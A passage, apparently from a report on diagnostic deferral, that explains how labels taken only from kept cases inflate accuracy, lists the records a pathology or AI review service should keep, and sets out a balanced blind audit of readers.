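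Correctness labels can also mislead if they come only from cases that readers chose to keep. Suppose a pathologist sees 100 rare tumours, diagnoses 60 and gets 57 of those right, an accuracy of 95%. If the pathologist would have got only 20 of the other 40 right, accuracy across all 100 is 77%. Software trained on the 60 kept cases would send this pathologist every rare tumour, including those the pathologist would have deferred. To correct this, the service needs the pathologist's provisional diagnosis for each deferred case.

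Deferral labels such as "out of focus" and "missing stain" are still worth learning from, because software trained to recognize these problems could request a new scan or stain before anyone opens the case. Developers should keep these labels separate from deferrals made out of doubt.

### Records a service needs

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Reason for each deferral | Separating doubt from poor images, missing tests and local rules |
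| Provisional diagnosis and a probability, entered before the case moves on | Estimating how often the reader would have been wrong on deferred cases |
| Reader, date and time | Comparing readers and detecting changes over a shift or over years |
| Reader's specialty and type of case | Estimating the effect of specialty separately from difficulty |
| How the case reached the reader | Checking whether assignment was close to random |
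| Final outcome and how it was established | Labelling each answer right or wrong |
| Random audit of kept cases | Measuring the error rate among answers that nobody else would have checked |

Recording a reason and a provisional diagnosis for each of the 165 deferrals in Arizona would have taken little extra effort and would have shown whether Reader D was overcautious or had good reason to doubt.

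For an AI reviewer, the service should also keep the software version, the probabilities it gave, the threshold in use and the final decision, as Chandrasekaran recommends. Someone can then work out why the software deferred a case, even if the threshold has since changed.

The audit should cover a similar number of cases from each reader. A flat 5% sample of kept cases in Arizona would have checked about 24 of Reader A's and 2 of Reader J's. The auditor should diagnose each case without seeing the first reader's diagnosis and should be able to defer. Each audited case then has two independent readings, so the audit also supplies some of the shared cases needed to separate difficulty from caution. Including a few deferred cases, without marking them as deferred, would show whether other readers also find them doubtful.
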